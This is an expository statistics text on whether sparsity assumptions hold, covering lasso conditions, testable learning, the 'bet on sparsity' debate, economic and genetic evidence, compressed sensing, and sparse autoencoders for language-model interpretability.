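The main theorem on the lasso requires the restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition depends only on the table of variables, and the user has the whole table, so checking it requires only computation. But Dobriban and Fan (2013), in *Regularity Properties for Sparse Regression*, prove that deciding whether a table satisfies the condition is NP-hard, and so is checking two weaker conditions that theorists use in its place.

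Hardness in the worst case doesn't rule out an easy answer for a particular table. Two identical columns, for example, show immediately that the condition fails. There is also a quick test that can show that it holds. Suppose each variable has an average square of exactly 1, and let μ be the largest absolute average product of any two different columns. The entries of the vectors v in the condition have absolute values that add up to at most 2√s‖v‖, so

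(1/n)‖Xv‖² ≥ ‖v‖² − μ(|v₁| + … + |vₚ|)² ≥ (1 − 4sμ)‖v‖².

If μ is below 1/(4s), the condition holds with γ = 1 − 4sμ. For ten relevant variables, every average product must be below 0.025. Checking this for 10,000 variables takes about 50 million comparisons, which is easy.

But this test rejects many suitable tables. Even if 10,000 columns are independent, the largest of these products will be about 0.25 by chance with 500 observations, and bringing it below 0.025 takes about 50,000 observations. That is more observations than variables, so we could run ordinary least squares instead.

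Dobriban and Fan also prove a counterpart to the earlier result for normally distributed tables. If the population meets the weakest of the three conditions, then with high probability a large enough sample meets it too. The values don't have to be normal, as long as they are not too extreme.

### Learners that test their assumptions

The quick test for tables can be trusted when it accepts, even though it checks something other than the full condition. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) generalizes this idea into a framework now called testable learning. The paper studies yes/no labels and makes no assumption about how they arise. The learner only has to return a rule whose risk is within ε of the lowest in its class. For many classes, the known fast algorithms can guarantee this only if the inputs follow a particular distribution,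 such as the normal.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan pair such a learner with a tester that accepts or rejects the data. The pair must meet two requirements:

1. Whatever the source of the data, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner nevertheless returns a rule that misses the guarantee.
2. If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the tester must probably accept.

Without the second requirement, a tester could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything.

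Held-out error cannot show whether the assumption is false, because it can be the same in either case. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner's rule gets 25% of new cases wrong. The class may contain a nearly perfect rule that the learner missed because the inputs violate the assumption, and then the tester should reject. But the inputs may instead satisfy the assumption, with every rule in the class having a risk of at least 24%, and then the tester should accept.

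Testing directly whether the inputs are normally distributed doesn't work either. Someone could draw an enormous list of points from a normal distribution, then create a source that picks each input at random from the list. Until a point repeats, anyone who hasn't seen the list can't tell this source from the normal distribution. Yet the total variation distance between the two is 1, the largest possible, because the normal distribution gives the finite list a probability of zero.

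The tester that Rubinfeld and Vasilyan construct checks less than this. It is for halfspaces, rules that answer "yes" when a weighted sum of the variables exceeds a threshold, and for inputs that should follow a standard normal distribution. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each variable, it estimates how often the absolute value exceeds a high cutoff, and rejects if this happens too often.
2. It draws new examples and discards those with a value beyond the cutoff.
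3. It computes the average of every product of variables up to a certain degree, such as x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃⁴.
4. It compares each average with its value under the normal distribution. For x₁x₂ this is 0, and for x₁²x₃⁴ it is 1 × 3 = 3. If any average is too far off, it rejects, and otherwise it accepts.

If the tester accepts, the learner fits a polynomial in the variables to the labels and turns it into a yes/no rule.

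These averages are enough because the proof of the learner's guarantee requires only that some low-degree polynomial approximates each halfspace well on the actual inputs. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show that such a polynomial exists if the inputs, viewed along any single direction, rarely take extreme values and don't pile up in a narrow interval. They also show that any distribution with nearly the right averages has both properties. The guarantee for halfspaces therefore holds even if the tester accepts a source that is far from normal, such as the enormous list.

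For a fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of variables, but the method isn't practical. At ε = 0.1, the formula in step 3 gives a highest degree of about 281,000. Follow-up work from the same year reduced the exponent in the running time from roughly 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², which is also the best known exponent for learning halfspaces under the normal distribution without a tester.

For other classes, testing takes far more time than learning. A convex set is a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A known algorithm learns convex sets from normally distributed inputs in time that grows roughly like p^√p for fixed ε, where p is the number of variables. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair for this task needs time exponential in p.

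Their proof uses the same kind of list. In high dimensions, nearly all the points on it can be corners of a convex set, so for almost any selection of them, some convex set contains the selected points and no others on the list. The labels of unseen points can therefore be as unpredictable as coin tosses, even though some convex set fits them all. This makes learning convex sets from this source hopeless, although the same source did no harm to a learner of halfspaces.

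More recent work extends the tests to assumptions about noise. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) considers halfspaces with a threshold of zero and normally distributed inputs. Its noise assumption is that each label is flipped with a probability that may depend on the input but stays below a fixed limit under one half. Its tester-learner checks both the noise and the inputs, and it runs in time polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) addresses the same problem for halfspaces with any threshold. According to *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), researchers have also applied the framework to distribution shift, where new cases come from a different source than the training data.

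These testers for halfspaces don't need to establish that some halfspace predicts the labels well, because the guarantee only compares the learner with the best halfspace. That assumption can be tested separately. *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (2026) studies tests that must work for any distribution of inputs and use only random labelled examples. Such a test has to distinguish labels that follow a halfspace exactly from labels that every halfspace gets wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A user with enough data to run this test also has enough to learn the halfspace.

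## Is it a good bet to assume that the world is sparse?

### A bet with nothing to lose

A user who cannot confirm sparsity from the data may still have a practical reason to assume it. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman gave one in their 2001 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* and called it the "bet on sparsity". Tibshirani restated it in a later essay, which the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed in a blog post of 2013. The argument runs as follows:

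1. If the truth is sparse, methods such as the lasso can estimate it efficiently.
2. If the truth is dense, no method can recover it without a large amount of data per parameter.
3. We should therefore use a sparse method.

A sparse method is the better choice, however unlikely sparsity is, if it does better than other methods in a sparse world and no worse in a dense one. In a contribution to the discussion of *Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis* (2025), Gelman compares this argument to Pascal's wager.

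It also has nearly the same form as a reply to Hume that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach developed in the 1930s. Suppose we want to know what share of emeralds is green in the long run, and we always predict that the share observed so far will continue. If the share settles to a limit, our predictions will eventually come as close to it as we like. If it never settles, there is no limit for any method to find. Reichenbach concluded that we have nothing to lose by using induction, even though we can't show that it will work.

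Reichenbach's claim that no method can succeed when there is no limit is true by definition, because success means finding the limit. (His argument has trouble in the good case, where infinitely many other rules reach the same limit but disagree about every finite sample.) The corresponding claim in the bet on sparsity, that no method does well when the truth is dense, could be false, because a dense truth still exists and a method might find part of it.

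Tibshirani's wording is about recovering the underlying model, and it is true that no method can accurately estimate each of a thousand small coefficients with little data per parameter. But this justifies betting on sparsity only if no other method does better than the sparse one in any respect the user cares about. That condition fails in the earlier example with a thousand equal coefficients, where ridge regression had less than a third of the error of the lasso at its usual threshold, with only one observation per coefficient.

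### Signals too weak to select

Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, consider a harder case, in which all the variables together explain very little of the outcome. Their benchmark is to ignore the variables and always predict zero, with the outcome measured from its average. They call the signals weak if this benchmark is nearly unbeatable. More exactly, the ratio of its error to that of the best possible predictor approaches 1 as the data grow, even though the best predictor knows the distribution from which the coefficients come. (Error here leaves out the noise in the outcome, which no method can predict.)

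Even in this case, ridge regression beats the benchmark with probability approaching 1, provided its penalty is more than half the best value. Cross-validation finds a penalty close to the best one. The lasso doesn't beat the benchmark at any penalty, and it matches the benchmark only when the penalty is so strong that no variables are selected.

We can see why by taking uncorrelated variables that each have an average square of 1. The least-squares estimate of a coefficient b then equals b plus noise with variance σ²/n. Ridge regression multiplies every estimate by the same factor c. Compared with an estimate of zero, this changes the expected squared error by

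c²(b² + σ²/n) − 2cb².

If c is small enough, the c² term is negligible next to the c term, so the change is negative however small b is. Ridge regression can therefore gain a little from every variable that has an effect, without identifying which ones do.

The lasso keeps some variables and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. If a variable's true coefficient is b, an estimate is more accurate than zero only if it lies between 0 and 2b. When b is far smaller than the noise, an estimate usually passes the lasso's threshold because of noise, and exceeds it by much more than 2b. The variables that the lasso keeps therefore mostly add error. Raising the threshold reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones useful.

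But the gain from ridge regression is small. Suppose we have 500 observations of 300 variables, and someone who knew all the coefficients could predict 5% of the variance of the outcome. By Shen and Xiu's formula, ridge regression would predict about 0.45% on new cases, less than a tenth of that 5%. An investor predicting stock returns might find that valuable, but a scientist who wants to know which variables matter would learn almost nothing. The premise about dense worlds is therefore roughly right about recovering the model but wrong about prediction.

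Sparsity alone doesn't make a sparse method work, because the effects also have to be strong enough to stand out from the noise. Shen and Xiu show this in the sparsest possible case, where only one of n quantities differs from zero and each is measured once with noise of variance 1. The benchmark is to estimate every quantity as zero. If the square of the nonzero quantity is at most log(n)/100 and n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 1/√n, no penalty makes the lasso beat the benchmark. For n = 10,000, the condition covers true values up to about 0.3 in size, and the probability is at least 99%. Ridge regression beats the benchmark at some penalty with probability at least one half. This isn't impressive either, since moving the estimates slightly from zero towards the measurements helps whenever the measurement of the nonzero quantity has the right sign.

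Simulations with 500 observations and 300 variables show the same pattern. When about a fifth of the variables had an effect and together explained half of the variance, both methods beat the benchmark, and the lasso typically did better than ridge regression. When the same variables explained only 5% of the variance, the lasso just matched the benchmark in the median sample and was clearly worse in a quarter of the samples, while ridge regression beat it in more than three quarters. The results at 5% were similar when four fifths of the variables had an effect.

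Shen and Xiu found a similar contrast between two methods that combine many decision trees. Random forests, which average trees grown separately, used all 300 variables and beat the benchmark in more than half of the samples with weak signals. Boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, used about 28 variables on average and performed poorly.

Weak signals are common in economics. Shen and Xiu collected about 20,000 regression results that leading journals published in 2022. A quarter of those in economics explained less than 9.7% of the variance of the outcome. In finance, the figure was 5.8%. Journals probably prefer stronger results, so unpublished regressions may explain even less.

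### Is there a model to recover?

Gelman objects to the bet because, in his experience, no coefficient in social science is exactly zero. In his 2013 post, he gives the example of surveys that ask people how many others of a certain kind they know. Older people know more older people, and women know more women. With enough data, he argues, we would find that the difference between old and young is not quite the same for men as for women, that it varies with distance, and that the effect of distance differs between New York and Los Angeles.

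He accepts that a small sample can't recover all these effects but denies that this is a loss, because if the truth is a continuous mix of effects, there is no discrete list of causes to find. He expects chemistry to be different, since there one can look for the few compounds that make up a substance. In the 2025 comment, he adds another exception, images that contain separate objects such as stars or organs.

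A reader of the blog replied that many of these effects must be close enough to zero to treat as zero, in which case the theory of approximate sparsity would apply. Gelman answered that the effects in his problems come in every size from large to tiny, rather than as a few large ones and many tiny ones. They disagree about facts, and the answer may differ from one subject to another.

The same reader pointed out that every model leaves out infinitely many variables, which sets their coefficients to zero. Even a randomized experiment assumes that some effects are zero, such as any effect of the random assignment on the outcome other than through the treatment. Gelman conceded that his own models are sparse in that sense, since he includes only a few predictors and their interactions. But the zeros in an experiment are better supported than the lasso's. The experimenter uses a random device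 to make sure that the treatment is unrelated to people's other characteristics, whereas the lasso sets a coefficient to zero because the estimate was small.

Gelman uses sparse models himself and thinks that they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable. None of these advantages depends on the truth being sparse. He rejects the common claim that sparse models are less prone to overfitting, because a strong penalty on a dense model also prevents overfitting.

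His way out works for someone who wants to describe or predict. It doesn't help an economist who needs one coefficient, such as the effect of a policy, and has to adjust for a dense set of other influences. The economist is trying to recover a definite quantity, and a mistake about the other influences can bias the estimate.

### Six economic data sets

Whether sparsity is a good bet depends partly on how often the truth is sparse. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2017), Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri looked for sparsity in six data sets that other economists had used for prediction, and they summarized the results in a column for VoxEU, a website on economic research. Two of the data sets cover the wider economy (activity in the United States and growth across countries), two cover finance (the return on the American stock market and differences between individual stocks), one covers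 crime rates in American states, and one covers court rulings on government seizures of private property.

Their method treats q, the share of relevant predictors, as unknown. Each predictor has probability q of being relevant. Relevant predictors have coefficients drawn from a distribution centred on zero, and the rest have coefficients of zero. The spread of that distribution is also unknown, so the model can keep many coefficients small. Otherwise, large models would overfit and the comparison would favour small ones from the start. The researchers begin with a prior distribution, which expresses their assumptions about these unknowns, and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution, which shows which values of q are plausible.

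Only the crime data supported a small q. In those data, one predictor had a 65% probability of being relevant, and the model rarely included any other. For growth across countries and stock market returns, the most plausible model used every predictor. The data on American economic activity favoured models with about a quarter of the predictors, but many different sets of that size predicted about equally well, so the researchers could not identify a single sparse model. When they used a prior that strongly favoured small models, clearer patterns of sparsity appeared in all six data sets.

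They conclude that economic data are rarely informative enough to single out a sparse model, and that when the data seem to do so, this may be an illusion. This is a weaker claim than saying that the true model is dense, because even if only one of several near-duplicate predictors matters, the data may not show which one.

Fava and Lopes (2021) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, re-examining the method with other priors for the coefficients. They found that the pattern of sparsity depends on the prior. They also argue that the model can shrink coefficients so strongly that it selects variables indirectly. A predictor may then count as relevant although its coefficient is almost zero, so a large q doesn't necessarily mean that many predictors matter. Since no test can distinguish a tiny coefficient from zero, it isn't surprising that the count of relevant predictors depends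 on assumptions about small coefficients.

Shen and Xiu analysed five similar data sets and a sixth of their own. They found weak signals in four of the six when the benchmark was a constant prediction, and in all six when the benchmark also used variables suggested by economic theory. They warn against inferring that many variables matter when ridge regression predicts better than the lasso, because this also happens when few variables matter and their effects are weak. Together, these studies give little reason to expect that the lasso will find a short, correct list of predictors in economic data, but they don't establish how many predictors matter.

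### Three studies with recoded controls

As the grue example showed, a truth that is sparse in one description may not be sparse in another. Tibshirani's statement of the bet allows for this, since it assumes that the truth is sparse "in some basis", meaning after some re-description of the variables. The lasso, however, favors only solutions that are sparse in the columns it is given.

Suppose we want to control for age in a group of people aged 20 to 79, and the true effect of age is a single step at 50. The usual coding has a yes/no column for each age except one reference age, say 20. All thirty columns from 50 to 79 have the same non-zero coefficient. If the columns instead mean "at least 21", "at least 22" and so on, only the "at least 50" column has a non-zero coefficient. The two tables contain the same information. Kolesár and colleagues use such a step to argue that there is no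 particular reason to expect the common coding to give a sparse model. Economists use that coding because the choice makes no difference with least squares.

Squares of variables create a similar problem. If an outcome depends only on x², a model with the columns x and x² needs one coefficient. If we subtract the average m from x before squaring, the model needs two (apart from the constant), because x² = (x − m)² + 2m(x − m) + m².

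Kolesár and colleagues also calculate how likely a randomly chosen description is to be sparse. They start with a truth that has a single non-zero coefficient and rotate the columns in a random direction. With p variables, the probability that the result is still sparse enough for the usual theorems falls roughly like p^(−p/4), which is below 1 in 10²¹ for 50 variables. Nobody chooses columns this way, so we can infer little from this probability about any actual table, but it does mean that a user can't expect to arrive at a sparse coding by accident.

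To see how much this matters in practice, they re-analysed three published studies, two of which appeared earlier as examples of sensitivity to dropped columns. The first is about whether legal abortion reduced crime, and it was used to illustrate the post double lasso when that method was new. Changing which redundant columns were dropped moved its estimates by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors. The researchers then shifted the variables by different constants before taking powers, staying within one standard deviation of the average. The estimated effect on violent crime ranged from −0.239 to 0.107, so its sign depended on the shift.

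The second study examines whether deaths among semi-skilled white soldiers in the Second World War opened up semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. It has 4,903 observations and 2,252 controls. The study keeps the controls that are statistically significant in a least-squares regression of either the outcome or the treatment, then estimates the effect with only those controls. The replication gave an estimate of 0.548 with a standard error of 0.167. When the researchers dropped different redundant columns, for example by choosing another reference state or year, the estimates ranged from 0.242, just short of statistical significance, to 0.657, more than four standard errors from zero. Ordinary least squares with all the controls gives 0.118 with a standard error of 0.126, which is compatible with no effect.

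This wide range comes partly from the selection rule. When Kolesár and colleagues used the post double lasso on the same data, the estimates varied by only about two thirds of a standard error.

The third study relates American voters' moral values to their support for Donald Trump. The survey measures how much people favour universal values, such as individual rights, over communal ones, such as loyalty. Changing the reference categories for county, occupation and similar controls moved the estimates by a third to a half of a standard error, far less than in the other two studies.

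### Two tests of sparsity

The result's sensitivity to recoding does not show that sparsity is false. Kolesár and colleagues therefore developed two tests for data with fewer controls than observations. The tests assume sparsity and check two of its consequences.

One test of sparsity compares how well the lasso and ordinary least squares fit. Least squares always leaves smaller residuals, because it uses every control and so also fits some of the noise. We can calculate how much smaller they should be if sparsity holds. If the gap is much larger than that, the controls that the lasso left out must explain some of the variation. Kolesár and colleagues apply the test separately to the outcome and the treatment, since the post double lasso requires sparsity in both regressions.

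The other test compares the two estimates of the effect. Under sparsity, both should be centred on the true value and the sparse one should be more precise, so chance should make them differ only by a limited amount. In the study of Black workers, the formula for the simple case of equal noise variances gives this difference a standard deviation of about 0.085. The actual difference is 0.43, about five times that standard deviation.

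For six of the seven outcomes in the three studies, at least one check rejected sparsity at the 5% level. Running three checks per outcome increases the risk of a false alarm, but the smallest p-value for each of the six was 0.4% or less, far too low for the number of checks to explain the rejections. For five outcomes, at least one check rejected sparsity in every version of the table that the researchers tried.

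In the crime study, the tests rejected sparsity only for the treatment. The regressions of crime rates on the controls passed, which fits Giannone and colleagues' finding that crime was their one sparse data set. But a sparse outcome regression is not enough for the post double lasso. Passing is also weak evidence of sparsity, because nobody has worked out in general how often these tests detect a failure. The three studies aren't a representative sample, so we can't infer from them how often sparsity fails elsewhere.

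Many economists check a least-squares estimate by reporting a sparse one beside it. Kolesár and colleagues argue that a large difference between the two is instead evidence against the sparse estimate, because least squares doesn't depend on sparsity.

The most a user can gain from sparsity in this setting is also modest. If the noise has the same variance for all n observations and there are p controls, an ideal sparse estimate has 1 − p/n times the variance of ordinary least squares. With one control for every five observations, the standard error falls by about 11%. Kolesár and colleagues surveyed 50 highly cited papers, 47 of which used sparse methods. Only one had more controls than observations, and 62% of the specifications had fewer than one control per five observations. Three quarters of the papers didn't describe the coding of the controls well enough to reconstruct it.

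In a May 2026 revision, they give much the same advice as Wüthrich and Zhu, which is to use ordinary least squares, with standard errors suited to many controls, unless the number of controls is close to or above the number of observations. When least squares is too noisy or impossible, some assumption is unavoidable. Anyone who assumes sparsity should explain, from knowledge of the subject, why it should hold in the coding they use. They can run the tests as a check, but shouldn't use them to choose a method.

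### Height and photographs

In genetics, whether the truth counts as sparse depends on the size of the study. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. Among people of European ancestry, these variants together predict about 40% of the variation in height.

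Twelve thousand is a large number of causes, but it is less than 1% of the roughly 1.4 million variants the researchers examined. With s = 12,000 and p = 1.4 million, the term s log(p/s) in the formula for the best possible error is nearly 60,000. A learner can expect a small error only with data from many times that number of people, as this study had.

The genetic effects on height are sparse enough for a study of 5.4 million people but far too dense for a study of 5,000. On average, each variant accounts for about 0.003% of the variation in height, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.006. With 5,000 people, the standard error of a correlation is 0.014, more than twice as large, so almost none of the effects would stand out. With 5.4 million people, the average effect is about 13 standard errors from zero.

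Photographs come closer to the ideal of a few large coefficients. In natural scenes, the strength of a pattern falls roughly as a power of its spatial frequency, so broad patches of light and dark account for most of the image. The coefficients also shrink quickly when ranked by size in a wavelet basis, where each building block describes detail of one size in one place. If an image has a million coefficients and the k-th largest is proportional to 1/k, the thousand largest contain all but about 0.06% of the sum of squares, although no coefficient is exactly zero. This is why image compression works so well, and it makes compressed sensing look like a clear success for the bet on sparsity.

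Adcock, Hansen and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Coherence Barrier* that sparsity is only part of the explanation. Their "flip test" works as follows:

1. Take the wavelet coefficients of an image, simulate a set of measurements, and reconstruct the image by the usual method.
2. Reverse the order of the coefficients, so that the values for broad patches and fine detail change places.
3. Simulate the same measurements of the reversed coefficients and reconstruct them by the same method.
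4. Put the reconstructed coefficients back in their original order and compare the two images.

Reversing the order of the coefficients doesn't change how many are large or how large they are. If sparsity alone explained the success, the second image should therefore be about as good as the first. It was much worse for measurements like those of a magnetic resonance scanner.

The reason is that a scanner of this kind measures patterns of different fineness, and its users measure mostly the coarse ones, where real images have most of their large coefficients. After the reversal, the large coefficients belong to fine detail, which the scanner barely measures. The method therefore relies on where the large coefficients are as well as how few there are. The order would make no difference with completely random weights, which treat all coefficients alike. The standard theorem about sparsity applies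 to random weights, but a scanner can't produce them.

### When the bet makes sense

A true theorem about a method thus may not explain the method's success. A method can also work when its assumption fails. In the study of voters, the lasso left out controls that clearly explained part of the vote in 2016, and both residual checks rejected sparsity. Yet the sparse estimate of the effect of moral values on that vote was −12.3 percentage points, and least squares gave −12.4, so the omitted controls evidently did not bias this estimate much. For the vote in the primaries, however, the two methods gave −7.8 and −5.3, so a user can't count on such agreement.

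When the goal is prediction, we usually don't have to bet, because we can fit both the lasso and ridge regression and use whichever predicts better on held-out data. One reader of Gelman's blog who did this with texts reported that the lasso sometimes predicted better, but ridge regression often did. The choice of coding also matters less here, because the held-out error measures how well the method works with the columns it was given.

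Held-out data offer no such check for a causal effect, where assuming sparsity becomes worth considering when there are about as many controls as observations, or more. Even then, Kolesár and colleagues mention an alternative: assuming a limit on the overall size of the control coefficients instead of on how many are nonzero. That assumption also needs a defence.

The case for sparsity is strongest when someone can explain in advance why a few effects should dominate in the chosen columns, and why those effects should be large compared with the noise. A chemist looking for the main compounds in a mixture may be able to do this if the columns are the known signatures of single compounds. An economist with 294 controls made from squares and products of eight variables will find it much harder. It also matters whether anyone would notice if the bet failed. A company that uses a short list to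 choose which compounds to test again will discover its mistakes in the next experiment, but a government that acts on a single biased estimate may never find out.

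## What do sparse methods find inside neural networks?

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks also assume sparsity, but nobody knows the true answer they are looking for. They have to learn the columns of the table as well as the coefficients, whereas a lasso user already knows what the columns mean.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number is usually hard to interpret because it rises and falls with several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network has many more concepts than numbers and gives each concept a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso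 give the example of the token "Canada", whose activations might be the sum of the directions for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C".

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to take such sums apart. It computes

z = f(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + c.

Here x is the list of activations, and each column of D is one entry in a learned dictionary. The list z gives the strength of each entry, and the function f sets most of these strengths to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize, on average over many tokens,

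‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|).

The second term is the lasso's penalty, which sets some strengths to zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 entries active at a time.

To interpret a dictionary entry, researchers look at the texts in which it is most active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions entries that earlier studies found for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. The entries can be read as the network's own concepts only if the network represents concepts as directions that add together, with few active at once. Training must also find the right directions, and it returns a full dictionary even if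 it finds the wrong ones.

### When does training find the true entries?

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the theory of dictionary learning assumes a particular process generated the data, then works out when a method recovers the true dictionary entries. These theorems therefore have the same form as the lasso's guarantee.

Suppose first that we already know the dictionary and only need to find which entries are active. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between two entries, which is 0 if all entries are perpendicular and 1 if two coincide. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if a combination uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 entries, no other combination that sparse gives the same activations. But with 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0205 however we arrange them, so the theorem covers at most 24 active entries, far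 fewer than the 80 to 320 in use.

A less strict condition, the restricted isometry property, resembles the design condition for the lasso. It requires every combination of a few entries to give activations about as large as the strengths in z. A big dictionary has too many combinations to check, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) checks only those that occur in the data, two at a time. The paper argues that independent training runs will give nearly the same dictionary and the same active entries if this weaker condition holds, the reconstruction is accurate, the data are plentiful and the concepts occur in varied combinations. Variety matters because if two concepts always occur together, a single entry for both fits as well as two. The paper reports that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy its version of the condition.

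This guarantee is about agreement between runs, which researchers can measure without knowing the truth. If two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, but two runs that agree may share a mistake. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same entries activate on a given input. For some dictionaries, any encoder (the part that computes z) has an equally accurate alternative that activates different entries on some inputs. Two researchers could then agree on the list of concepts but disagree about which ones a given text contains.

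Some theorems guarantee recovery of the true entries. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves recovery when hardly any activation contains more than one concept and no two true directions are less than 90 degrees apart. At most 4,608 directions can meet the second condition in 2,304 dimensions, but under the superposition hypothesis there may be far more concepts than that. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a theorem that allows concepts to outnumber dimensions and their number to be unknown, but it also requires a limit on how many concepts each activation contains, among other conditions.

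A language model is unlikely to meet conditions this strict. But the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so the method could still work without them.

### Tests with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. The two most similar directions have a cosine of about 0.5, so the theorem of Donoho and Elad applies only to data points built from a single direction. Even so, TopK found 99.9% of the true directions when all of them were equally common in the data.

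Three other popular variants found almost none of the 3,200 directions. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the data. The researchers then made some concepts thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what people see in language models. All four variants now explained about 71% of the variance, so a user could not have told the best from the worst by reconstruction error alone. TopK found 43% of the directions, and the others found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the directions the four variants found belonged to the most common concepts.

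These autoencoders had the right number of entries and the right number active at a time, but a real user knows neither number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied what happens when the number of active entries is wrong. They used 50 perpendicular directions whose occurrences were correlated, with an average of 11 active at a time. With 11 active entries, training found the true dictionary. With 18, it found many correct entries and some mixtures. With 5, every entry was a mixture of several concepts.

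The mixtures arise because they fit the data better. Suppose that concept B is rare, and that concept A occurs only with B, in half of B's cases. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose also that the autoencoder can use only one entry for these cases. If that entry is B, it misses A half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5. If the entry is B plus half of A, it is off by half of A every time, and the error falls to 0.25.

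In the experiment with 5 active entries, the learned dictionary had an error of 2.73 on 100,000 simulated data points, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the number of active entries is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. In a smaller test, they started training at the true dictionary but allowed 1.8 active entries instead of the correct 2, and training moved the learned dictionary away from the true one.

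This is worse than the lasso's mistake with the misleading third variable, where a wrong selection predicted almost as well as the right one. Here the wrong dictionary reconstructs better than the right one, so a researcher who compares dictionaries by their error at the same sparsity would discard the right one. Repeating the training would not necessarily help, because mixing lowers the error in every run.

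Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a partial check on the number of active entries. Mixed entries overlap, so they measure the average absolute cosine between entries, which was lowest at the true number in their simulations. In Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, this average rose steeply once fewer than about 200 entries were active, and classifiers built on the entries also worked best near that point. Many publicly available autoencoders use fewer than 100 active entries. The researchers warn that the average is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, so the check is better at ruling out numbers that are far too low than at finding the right one.

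### Concepts of the wrong shape

In the cases so far, the concepts were directions. Hindupur and colleagues examined concepts with other shapes and found that each type of autoencoder misses different ones.

In the standard type, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so in two dimensions it is active everywhere on one side of a straight line. The researchers placed several clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept, some near the origin and some further out. A line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. They graded entries by the F1 score, which is 1 when an entry is active for every case of a concept and for nothing else. The best entries scored 1 for outer clusters but never above 0.5 for inner ones, however many entries were active.

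Another weakness of TopK is that it uses the same number of entries, k, for every input. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters in a space of 128 dimensions, where the simplest varied in 6 dimensions and the most complex in 126. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no single k suits both a simple concept and a complex one.

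Language models seem to contain concepts of both awkward kinds. For example, earlier work found the days of the week arranged in a circle within a plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts two ways to describe such a shape. A dictionary of directions needs a group of entries whose combinations contain the circle, while a dictionary of points can use points along the circle as entries. Someone who examines the directions one at a time may not notice that they belong together.

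Hindupur and colleagues designed a new type of autoencoder, SpaDE, whose entries respond to the distance from learned landmarks and whose number of active entries can vary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. On activations from an image model, some of its entries perfectly matched some classes of photograph, such as gas pumps and French horns. They acknowledge that SpaDE also assumes that different concepts lie far apart. To choose an assumption that fits better, a designer needs some knowledge of how the network arranges its concepts, which is what the autoencoder was meant to discover.

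### Readable entries from random networks

On real activations, researchers often judge a dictionary by whether people can understand its entries. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this standard can detect learning. It compares language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies that had learned nothing because their parameters were random numbers.

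Heap and colleagues sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder. A language model described each entry from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge where the entry was active in other texts. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. The scores differed more in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model new random numbers for each token, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

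A possible explanation is that text is sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages. If the input is a sparse combination Dz and a random layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the result is (WD)z, a sparse combination of new directions with the same strengths. An autoencoder can therefore find readable entries that the network never learned. In the random models, many entries responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some were still easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that the average score doesn't show whether sparse autoencoders find something real in trained networks. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

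Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version they kept every dictionary entry within a cosine of 0.8 of a random starting direction. Its scores were close to those of a fully trained autoencoder:

| Measure | Fully trained | Entries kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
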